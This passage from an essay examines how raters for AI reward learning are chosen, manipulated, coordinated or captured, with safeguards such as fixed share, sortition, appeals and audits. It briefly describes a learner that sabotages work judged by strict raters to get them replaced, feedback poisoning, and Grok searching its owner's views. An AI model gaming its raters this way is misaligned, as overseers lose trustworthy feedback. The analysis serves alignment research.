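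Choosing the better conference requires knowing how far apart the three values are, not just their order. The conference with mostly application papers has an expected value of 6.6 and the one with mostly benchmark papers 5.6. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, these figures would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the benchmark conference would be the better choice. The nearly infallible professor prefers application papers in both cases, so this professor's answers can't distinguish them. A professor with a $\beta$ of 1 would wrongly prefer benchmark papers about 5 percent of the time in the first case and 27 percent in the second, so the frequency of these mistakes reveals the size of the gap. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* showed that less accurate raters are often more informative for this reason. A filter that kept only the most accurate raters would lose the information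 in those mistakes.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of the task 25 times each, with 1,000 steps per run. The learner that chose when and whom to ask earned the most reward and estimated the papers' values most accurately. It recommended the best conference about three times as often as a system that acted at random. Two of the learners with a fixed schedule found the best conference about as often, but they spent more time asking questions. When the learner could decide when to ask but had to ask a random professor, it usually failed to identify the best conference, so most of the benefit came from choosing the person.

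They also simulated a vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were Covid tests, from a cheap symptom survey to an expensive laboratory test. The learner identified the better of two vaccines with few tests. A system that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial because it spent nothing on tests, but it did not identify the better vaccine.

The choice of rater is harmless here because all the teachers have the same values. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* proves that, with enough random questions, the learner's beliefs converge on the true reward whichever teachers it asks, as long as no teacher guesses completely at random or is perfectly accurate. In Armstrong's terms, the process is uninfluenceable because no answer changes what the papers are worth to the student.

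If two raters want different things, a learner that assumes they agree will drift towards whichever of them it asks more often. This drift would not be deliberate manipulation, because the learner's calculations treat the reward as a fixed fact. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of raters' accuracy could reflect seniority, education or cultural background, leading the system to consult some groups too rarely. They suggest auditing the estimates and setting fairness constraints on how often the system consults each group.

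Giving the learner a more realistic picture of its raters could make matters worse. If a developer tells the learner that Ada and Ben disagree, but still defines its reward as whatever the person it consulted prefers, the learner is like the child who knows both answers in advance and can choose whom to ask. A learner that knows its raters disagree needs a rule for combining their views that does not depend on which of them it asks.

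### Manipulation by designers and outsiders

People have more obvious reasons than a learner does to influence whose judgments count. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, listed the ways to do it. He calls any action a manipulation if it changes society's combined values so that the result suits the person who acts. His table sorts manipulations by the three decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation, and gives an example of each:

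| | By design | By implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None |

Design covers the rules someone builds into the system, while implementation covers what people do to one another once those rules exist. The last cell is empty because Baum treats any change in how votes are counted, even by a hacker, as a change of design.

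Raters would mostly face milder forms of manipulation. A developer could recruit from a platform whose workers share its outlook, or write instructions that hint at the preferred answer. Baum also mentions nonviolent ways to keep people from voting, such as parties telling their rivals' supporters the wrong election day and employers refusing time off to vote. Posting every rating task during one region's night would exclude raters there in much the same way.

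Many manipulations would be hard to spot, because designers can pick whichever defensible theory of who should give feedback produces the answer they already wanted. In the medical chatbot example, support for plain answers ranged from 30 to 80 percent, depending on the theory used. A company that preferred plain answers could cite self-determination and keep its current raters. That choice alone wouldn't prove bad faith, though a company would be easier to believe if it settled on a theory before seeing the figures.

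Outsiders can interfere too, by breaking into the system to add or remove votes or by deceiving the people who run it. They might feed a classifier misleading input so that it recognises the wrong people. Someone could also poison the feedback by submitting judgments meant to make the trained system misbehave.

In Baum's most extreme case, one country builds an AI system powerful enough to be worth a war and, out of fairness, has it follow the values of everyone alive. A second country, which spent its money on weapons, kills the first country's population. The system then follows the survivors' values, and nothing in its rules forbids this. Baum noted in 2024 that AI systems that combine a society's values were uncommon and mostly used for research. The reward models discussed here are far from valuable enough to motivate mass killing.

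Baum's point about past killings already applies. Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas if genocide had not reduced their numbers, and Baum writes that they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations. Even a random sample of living people therefore under-represents those views. Better sampling cannot correct this because the missing people were never born.

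Baum's definition of manipulation includes some good cases, such as the campaign for women's suffrage and the teaching of ethics, which changes what students value. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good manipulations from bad ones. They can't get it from society's combined values, because manipulation changes those values.

### Organised raters and fake accounts

Raters who agree on their answers beforehand can gain a good deal of influence, especially on questions where the other raters are divided. Suppose 80 raters split evenly between blunt and gentle answers, and 20 more have agreed to choose blunt every time. The split becomes 60 to 40, and after the training step used for Ada and Ben, the system gives blunt answers 69 percent of the time instead of 50. If the developer keeps only the majority's answer, one organised rater is enough to break the tie. But if 60 of the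 other raters preferred gentle answers and 40 preferred blunt ones, the group would need 21 members to win.

The 20 could also be one person with 20 accounts. Personhood credentials would make that harder, but they would not stop 20 real people from agreeing on what to say. Weighting raters by agreement may help such a group, since its members agree with one another. If raters could report each other as bots, an organised group could use the reports to remove people who might outvote it, as the Citizens' Council used its challenges in Monroe.

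Public feedback buttons make it easier for outsiders to influence who does the rating, because the developer does not recruit the people who press them. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes the privacy policy of xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. The policy allows xAI to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to improve the service, but the company does not fully explain what part these ratings play in training. A vocal minority influenced the chatbot Tay in much the same way, without feedback buttons.

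In the full loop, which remains theoretical, an organised group could leave after one round and still get the result it wants. The table applies the two toy rules from the example of Ada and Ben to this pool. In the first round, everyone counts equally. Then the 20 leave, and each remaining rater's weight depends on the share the reward model predicts for that rater's answer.

| Round | Raters | Predicted share for blunt, weights equal to shares | Predicted share for blunt, weights equal to squared shares |
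|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 divided evenly, plus the 20 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | The 80 | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | The 80 | 60% | 84% |
| 4 | The 80 | 60% | 96% |

The remaining raters are evenly divided throughout. Without a loop, the next round of judgments would have returned the share to 50 percent.

Whether it is an abuse for raters to organise depends on what they are for. If a developer uses their ratings as independent evidence of what people think, agreeing on how to rate spoils that evidence, even if every rater is sincere. If raters hold authority on behalf of the public, organising is normal, as it is among voters. It can also help the developer, as it would if speakers of a small language agreed to mark down clumsy translations.

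### Grok and its owner

In July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, people noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt, which he describes in *Grok* (Willison, 2025). He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and its visible reasoning included a note that his stance could provide context. It then answered "Israel".

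MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reported that the data scientist Jeremy Howard counted 64 citations for one such question, 54 of which concerned Musk's views. Grok's behaviour varied. For another user, it looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that Grok did not look for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

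The instructions that xAI gave Grok, which it would repeat on request, told it to look for sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok turned to Musk when a user asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. He thought the behaviour was probably unintended. Four days later xAI gave nearly the same explanation. It said that when a user asked the model what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI had already written that this was not the policy it wanted, and it now added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

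xAI had an interest in calling the behaviour an accident, but Willison had reached the same view from the outside before the company explained itself. If they are right, nobody captured anything. Grok was also choosing a source for an answer, which is different from choosing a rater for training. The case is still the closest thing to a public example of a model working out for itself whose opinion should count, and what it settled on was its owner. A developer who let a model choose raters could get a similar result without asking for it.

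Owners also steer on purpose, mostly by ordinary means. CBS News reports that developers write manuals setting out the ethical stances they prefer, and human reviewers or AI systems use these manuals to evaluate a chatbot's responses. xAI told its raters, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to a Business Insider investigation cited by CBS News. In the same documents, xAI wrote that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, or pretend that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

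An owner can replace the raters as well as instruct them. In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team, which had 1,500 members before the cut, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* says the company was cutting generalists while hiring specialists. Specialists are a sensible choice for questions about medicine or finance, and neither report suggests a political motive. But the layoffs removed about a third of the team in one evening and left fewer ordinary people to judge matters such as tone, on which specialists have no special authority.

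Musk went further in August 2026, when he told the staff of SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, that Grok would learn from the company's internal data, including their own contributions. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that he called them, in a sense, Grok's parents and said it would inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs. His reason, according to the Ukrainian report InternetUA's *Маск хоче навчати Grok на думках працівників SpaceX* (2026), was that he considers them some of the best people on Earth. The company had not said which data it would use, and records of aerospace work may teach a model more about rockets than about values. Still, Musk was unusually frank about who he thinks should have standing.

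Whoever chooses the raters and their instructions cannot guarantee the result. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises tests in which The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. Musk had publicly promised to make Grok less "woke". By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

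Insiders other than the owner can also interfere. PolitiFact recounts that in February 2025, users of X found that somebody had altered Grok to keep it from naming Musk when people asked who spreads misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. When Fortune tried the same questions, Grok's answer was that Musk amplifies disinformation. If the engineer was right, one employee had been able to change what millions of people read, on the owner's behalf or at least in his favour. A developer that wants to control its recognition rule must therefore also control who inside the company can change it.

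### What a developer's responsibility justifies

A developer can reply that choosing the raters is its job. Newspapers choose their editors, and hardly anyone calls that capture. If the medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose, the patient's family will hold the company responsible, not the anonymous raters. It would be unfair to hold the company responsible for the judgments of raters it could not choose or dismiss. Coyne's first role for raters, extending the designers' judgment, assumes that developers have this power.

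xAI's response in July 2025 is an example of the power put to good use. The model had adopted a bad rule about whose opinion mattered, and within days the company overruled it. A company that had handed the matter to an independent body, or to the model, might have taken longer. The argument also counts against letting a learned rule choose raters, since the company would still be responsible for the results but would have less control over them.

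The argument holds only for decisions whose consequences the company bears. Users who dislike Grok's opinions can switch to another chatbot, and the company then loses their business. The patients in country C can't switch, and a resistant infection may reach people who never used the chatbot. Baum also points to the common view that companies should maximise value for their shareholders. A company that held this view might choose raters who like flattering answers because flattery keeps people subscribed, and it would be acting responsibly towards its investors.

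Being responsible for the choice of raters doesn't entitle a company to disguise it. Baum compares a biased process for collecting society's values to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to look legitimate. By that standard, a company that announces it is training a model on its own employees' feedback does less wrong than one that hand-picks its raters and presents the result as what the public wants. People who know about the choice can object to it or leave.

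Keeping control also creates a technical problem. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If a developer can replace the raters at any time, a learner that plans ahead could earn more reward by giving the developer a reason to replace the strict ones. For instance, it might do visibly worse work on the tasks they judge. The learner would then in effect have chosen its raters, even though the developer acted in good faith.

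## Fixing part of the answer outside the loop

A developer can guard against a learner that steers the choice of its raters by keeping part of the recognition rule where neither the learner nor the current raters can change it. There are at least six ways to do this, and several have been used in other fields, such as file-sharing networks and citizens' assemblies. The complete loop is still theoretical, and so is their use in it.

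| What stays constant | What it mainly protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum weight for everyone on a list | Narrowing | Who is on the list |
| Random draws from a register | Narrowing, and drift in who the raters are | Who is on the register, and who replies |
| A higher bar for removal than for admission | Narrowing | A flood of newcomers |
| An appeal body that the system does not control | Capture and mistaken removals | People who never appeal |
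| A separate panel for audits | Nothing directly, though it can reveal all three failures | Whether anybody acts on the findings |
| A default course of action for the learner | Steering by the learner, and drift it causes in raters' opinions | Who chooses the default |

### Minimum weights and fixed seeds

Suppose the learned rule gives rater $i$ a weight $v_i$ in each round, and the weights add up to 1. The developer then mixes them with equal weights for all $n$ people on a fixed list:

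$$w_i=(1-a)\,v_i+\frac{a}{n}$$

Nobody's weight can fall below $a/n$. A group that makes up a share $p$ of the list has $pn$ members, so its total weight is at least $pn\times a/n=ap$. With $a=0.2$ and $p=0.1$, the minimum is 0.02, or 2 percent, even if the learned rule gives the group no weight.

The table applies this to a pool of 100 raters in which ten disagree with the other 90. The learned rule is the toy rule that squares predicted shares and left Ben with 1 percent of the weight after two rounds.

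| Round | Minority's weight with no minimum | Minority's weight with $a=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.14% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.00002% | 2.0% |

Two percent of the weight gives the minority very little influence. After the training step used for Ada and Ben, the system would give the minority's preferred answer 0.04 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent under equal weights. The minimum is more useful for helping the group regain weight later. If the learned rule began to double the group's odds every round, the group would have half the learned weight after six rounds. Without the minimum, a group starting from a weight of one in a billion would need thirty rounds.

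This formula comes from fixed share, a method that combines the predictions of several forecasters when the best one may change over time. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a limit on how much worse it can do than someone who knew in advance when to switch forecasters. With ten forecasters, 1,000 rounds and three switches, the limit is an average of about 0.13 a round, where the worst possible loss in a round is 1. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) tried fixed share on forecasts of disk failures, with settings ranging from almost entirely learned weights to equal ones. Every setting beat the best single forecaster by a similar margin, so learning the weights added little to averaging the forecasts equally.

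Disks either fail or keep working, which gives the method a score to learn from. Nobody can score raters' values this way, so the proof does not apply to them. The minimum still applies because it depends only on the formula.

The list has to stay fixed too. If $n$ counts only the current pool, a group that has disappeared from the pool has a $p$ of zero and therefore a minimum of zero. A minimum also protects anyone who got onto the list by fraud. If 30 percent of the accounts are bots, the bots keep at least 6 percent of the weight. A minimum also does little to prevent capture, since a group with a fifth of the places could still hold up to 84 percent of the weight.

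Designers can instead reserve the fixed share for a seed, a few users they trust from the start. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina did this in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* for file-sharing networks, where some users spread fake or infected files. Users score one another, and the scores of trusted users count for more, much as in PageRank. In every round, a share $a$ of all trust goes to the seed. A group whose members trust only one another, and whom nobody else trusts, keeps only $1-a$ of its trust each round, so at $a=0.2$ it has 11 percent of its original trust left after ten rounds. In simulations, the method greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70 percent of users were colluding.

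The calculation doesn't depend on why outsiders distrust a group. In Aaronson's society of 98 people and a hated minority of 2, a seed drawn entirely from the 98 would take away the minority's trust in the same way. Spreading the fixed share over everyone would let the 2 keep their 2 percent. Kamvar and colleagues suggested a very small seed, such as the network's designers, and warned that a single colluder in it would compromise the results. Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) object that the method rewards the people in the seed and penalises everybody else. For raters, a seed of designers would come close to the capture that a fixed share is supposed to prevent.

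### Drawing raters by lot

Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly selected people to study a public question and make recommendations. DemocracyNext counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide. For a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center obtained 7,000 randomly selected addresses from the Federal Statistical Office, balanced by sex and age, for people aged 16 and over. AI companies have joined similar projects. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a public forum on AI agents with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* covers work with Anthropic and OpenAI. These projects collect opinions on how AI should behave, and a developer could use the same approach to recruit the raters who compare answers.

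The register and the lottery stay fixed here. A group that makes up 1 percent of the register will be missing from a panel of 145 about 23 percent of the time, but its chance in the next draw is unchanged. If members recommended their successors instead, a group missing from the pool would be gone for good. A lottery also makes it hard for an organised group to place its members on the panel.

A panel of about 1,100 randomly drawn people is enough to estimate the answer to a yes-or-no question to within 3 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, whether it represents a large city or the whole world. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) proves a related result for many questions at once, in which the number of judgments needed depends on the desired precision and on how flexible the set of possible decisions is. Qiu takes the population as given, so a developer cannot use the theorem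 to choose a register.

Real lotteries are also less random than this. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) explains that organisers invite a large random sample, wait for volunteers, and then draw the panel from the volunteers so that it meets quotas for traits such as sex and education. Suppose a fifth of 7,000 invited people distrust technology companies, and 2 percent of them volunteer, compared with 5 percent of the others. Distrustful people will then make up 28 of the 308 volunteers, or 9 percent, compared with 20 percent of those invited. Quotas for age and sex would not correct this unless distrust were closely correlated with age or sex.

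In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used a lottery to draw a panel of 145 from the 1,394 raters in the existing PRISM dataset. They set quotas so that the panel roughly matched American adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. The lottery makes the smallest chance of selection as large as the quotas allow, which protects people with rare combinations of traits. They trained one model on the panel's judgments and another on all the raters' judgments, weighted by each rater's chance of being drawn. A language model then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the 75 principles that Americans had produced for *Collective Constitutional AI*.

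The panel's model beat a model trained on all the data without weights 62 percent of the time. The weighted model did so only 52 percent of the time, which is odd. If $L_i$ is the average training loss on rater $i$'s judgments, $\pi_i$ the chance of drawing that rater and $k$ the size of the panel $S$, then

$$E\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}L_i\Big]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

The left side is the panel's objective averaged over all possible draws, and the right side is the weighted model's objective. If representing the public better explained the gain, the two models should have done about equally well. But Sana and colleagues drew only one panel for the main test, and its model trained repeatedly on a tenth of the comparisons. They checked that larger training updates did not explain the ranking, though luck in the draw still might. The 52 percent is the safer estimate, but even that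 may partly reflect counting raters equally, since the unweighted model gave more weight to people who judged more pairs. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, so the panel resembled Americans mostly in its recorded characteristics.

### Making removal harder than admission

A one-way rule fixes a higher threshold for removing people than for admitting them. In the earlier example of an unreliable bot detector, ten checks cut 200 non-native English speakers to 56, because each check wrongly rejected 12 percent of them. If one pass is enough to get in but removal requires three failures in a row, the chance of wrongly removing a non-native speaker in each round falls to $0.12^3$, or 0.17 percent, and about 197 of the 200 remain after ten rounds.

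Requiring three failures in a row lets some bots stay longer. A detector that catches 90 percent of bots in one check would catch 73 percent three times in a row. The benefit also depends on the detector's errors being independent. If it mistakes a particular person's style for a bot's, that person will probably fail all three checks.

Easy admission also creates the risk that a user with a bad reputation will open another account. For this reason, Kamvar and colleagues wanted newcomers to gain no advantage from being new. A one-way rule for raters would need something like personhood credentials to stop people from rejoining this way, and even then an organised group of real people could join easily and be hard to remove.

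The rule doesn't guarantee anyone's influence either. If a pool of 100 raters includes ten from a minority and 400 people from the majority join, the minority's share falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, although nobody has lost a place. Venice's council more than doubled in size while its leading families were closing it. The rule must also cover weights, because a developer can keep a rater on the list and set that rater's weight to nearly zero.

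### Appeals

An appeal is the most direct protection against capture because it gives the final decision to someone other than whoever runs the rule. The body that hears the appeal must be independent of them, as the federal court was of the men of Appenzell. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Her proposal concerns how fast AI should develop, but raters would need a similarly independent body.

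Appeals do less to correct narrowing, because they help only people who appeal. In the original version of the detector example, ten checks wrongly removed 146 native speakers and 144 non-native speakers. Suppose half of the native speakers appeal but only a tenth of the non-native speakers do, perhaps because the forms are in English. If everyone who appeals wins, the non-native speakers' share of the pool rises from 7.9 percent to 8.8 percent, compared with 20 percent at the start. A body that also reviewed a random sample of removals could notice that the checks wrongly remove non-native speakers at a higher rate.

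The developer would lose some control, since it would have to keep raters it wanted to dismiss. That is hard to accept where a bad judgment could kill a patient, but easier where raters are supposed to represent the public.

### A panel used only for audits

A developer can also leave the loop unchanged and test its results. It recruits a separate panel that includes people the recognition rule rejected, and asks the panel to judge the system's answers, but never uses those judgments in training. Sana and colleagues came close to this when they used principles from one group of Americans to evaluate models trained on other people's judgments, although a language model did the judging.

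The panel must contain enough rejected people to estimate their opinion accurately. If the rule has removed 5 percent of raters, a random panel of 200 will include about ten of them, and the estimate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. Recruiting 100 accepted and 100 rejected raters separately reduces this to 5 points for each group. The developer can then compare the two groups and weight them by their true sizes to estimate what everyone thinks. Some of the rejected accounts will be bots, so the panel needs its own check that its members are people, different from the one it is auditing.

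Keeping the judgments out of training is hard. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system on the same 100 people and releases the version they like best. If each version would really satisfy half the public, and the errors are independent, the winner will appear to satisfy about 59 percent. Using the audit to choose a version makes it part of training, and its result is then too high. A new panel for the final test would correct this, but it costs more, and its judgments would not help improve the product.

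An audit of this kind could reveal narrowing, drift or capture, even if the remaining raters are all satisfied, but it cannot make anyone respond. A company that had captured its own recognition rule might not publish the findings.

### What raters would have said

The counterfactual method of Armstrong and colleagues addresses riggable learning, in which the learner can shift its expected reward by its own actions. In their example, an agent must maximise a reward set by a note in an envelope. If somebody wrote the note an hour ago, the agent cannot change the reward. If the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. If the reward is what somebody *would have* written had they never switched the agent on, writing a note is pointless, because that note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

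Formally, designers choose a default policy $\pi$, which may be to do nothing. In each possible environment $\mu$, they ask what the ordinary learning process $\rho$ would have concluded if the learner had followed that policy:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

The learner's real actions do not appear on the right side, so it can only discover the reward. The two-parent experiment used this learner for comparison, and it neither made the pointless visit to the mother nor refused to ask anyone.

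The method would also block one kind of drift if applied to raters. In the earlier example, a blunt chatbot raised its raters' support for blunt answers from 60 percent to 86 percent over twenty rounds. Raters who had never used the chatbot would presumably still be at 60 percent, and that would remain the target. But it is hard to find out what raters would have said without that exposure. A developer could set aside a group of people who do not use the system, but this becomes harder as more people use it, and the group may differ from everyone else.

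The method would also discard useful learning. Raters who have seen how safely a car drives can judge it better than those who have not, and the counterfactual raters never see it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, arguing that using the preferences people would have had without the AI system gives up on the system helping anyone improve those preferences. The method also cannot restrain an owner, because the owner sets the default. In Armstrong's experiment, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The father's answer would have counted if the designers had sent the learner west.

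### When the starting group is wrong

Each of these devices protects a choice that somebody made, and that choice may be bad. Most historical electorates were badly chosen by present standards, though their members seldom thought so. The reformers of 1832 rightly believed they were widening the British electorate, but they left about 91 percent of adults without a vote. If they had built a loop that guaranteed 20 percent of the weight to the voters of that year and divided the rest equally among all adults, those voters, 9 percent of adults, would have held 27 percent of the weight permanently. If those voters alone had decided who could join, everyone else might never have had any weight. A designer today has no obvious way to be sure of choosing better, and a loop that can drift has some chance of moving away from its mistakes.

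Asking the fixed group again later may not help. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He does not want to see conspiracy theories beforehand, but afterwards he wants to see nothing else. If designers record his wishes while he is a believer and hold them fixed, the system's best policy is to keep him one, and to draw him back in if he loses interest. Retraining on his current wishes would change nothing, because he would ask for the same again. Similarly, when Swiss men were asked in 1959 whether women should vote in federal elections, they voted to keep the electorate as it was.

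The objection is decisive against a narrow seed that nobody can revise. It is weaker against a broad one, because leaving people out usually does more damage than letting too many in. In the medical chatbot example, 47 percent of all users prefer plain answers, but counting only users in country A raises the figure to 80 percent. If designers instead include all users and mistakenly add people who should not count, equal to 10 percent of that number and all preferring plain answers, the figure rises only to 52 percent. A broad group can also discover its mistake later, because it already includes the people who would complain about being left out. This reply works better for values than for facts, where adding people who are usually wrong makes the majority less accurate.

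Designers can also fix a procedure for revising the group and let the group change. For example, they could draw a new panel from an updated register every two years and let anyone who claims to be affected apply to the appeal body. They have to judge how hard to make revision. Carroll and colleagues consider a very cautious test that lets a system act only if the person would be at least as well off as without the action, by every set of preferences they could come to hold. In several of their examples, doing nothing is the only option that passes. Giving every existing voter a veto over revisions would be just as paralysing.

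The regress returns here because a procedure for revising the group needs people to run it, and somebody must choose them. The state decides who is on its register, politicians usually appoint judges, and the developer is likely to recruit the auditors. Moving the decision outside the loop can still help if the outsiders do not exclude the same people. A national electorate that already included women passed the equal-rights rule that overrode Appenzell's men, although women had needed men's consent to join that electorate.

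A developer that plans to rely on several safeguards can first check whether they all exclude the same people. If its register, appeal body and audit panel all require an identity document, all three exclude the 800 million or more people who have none, and the audit will not reveal the omission.
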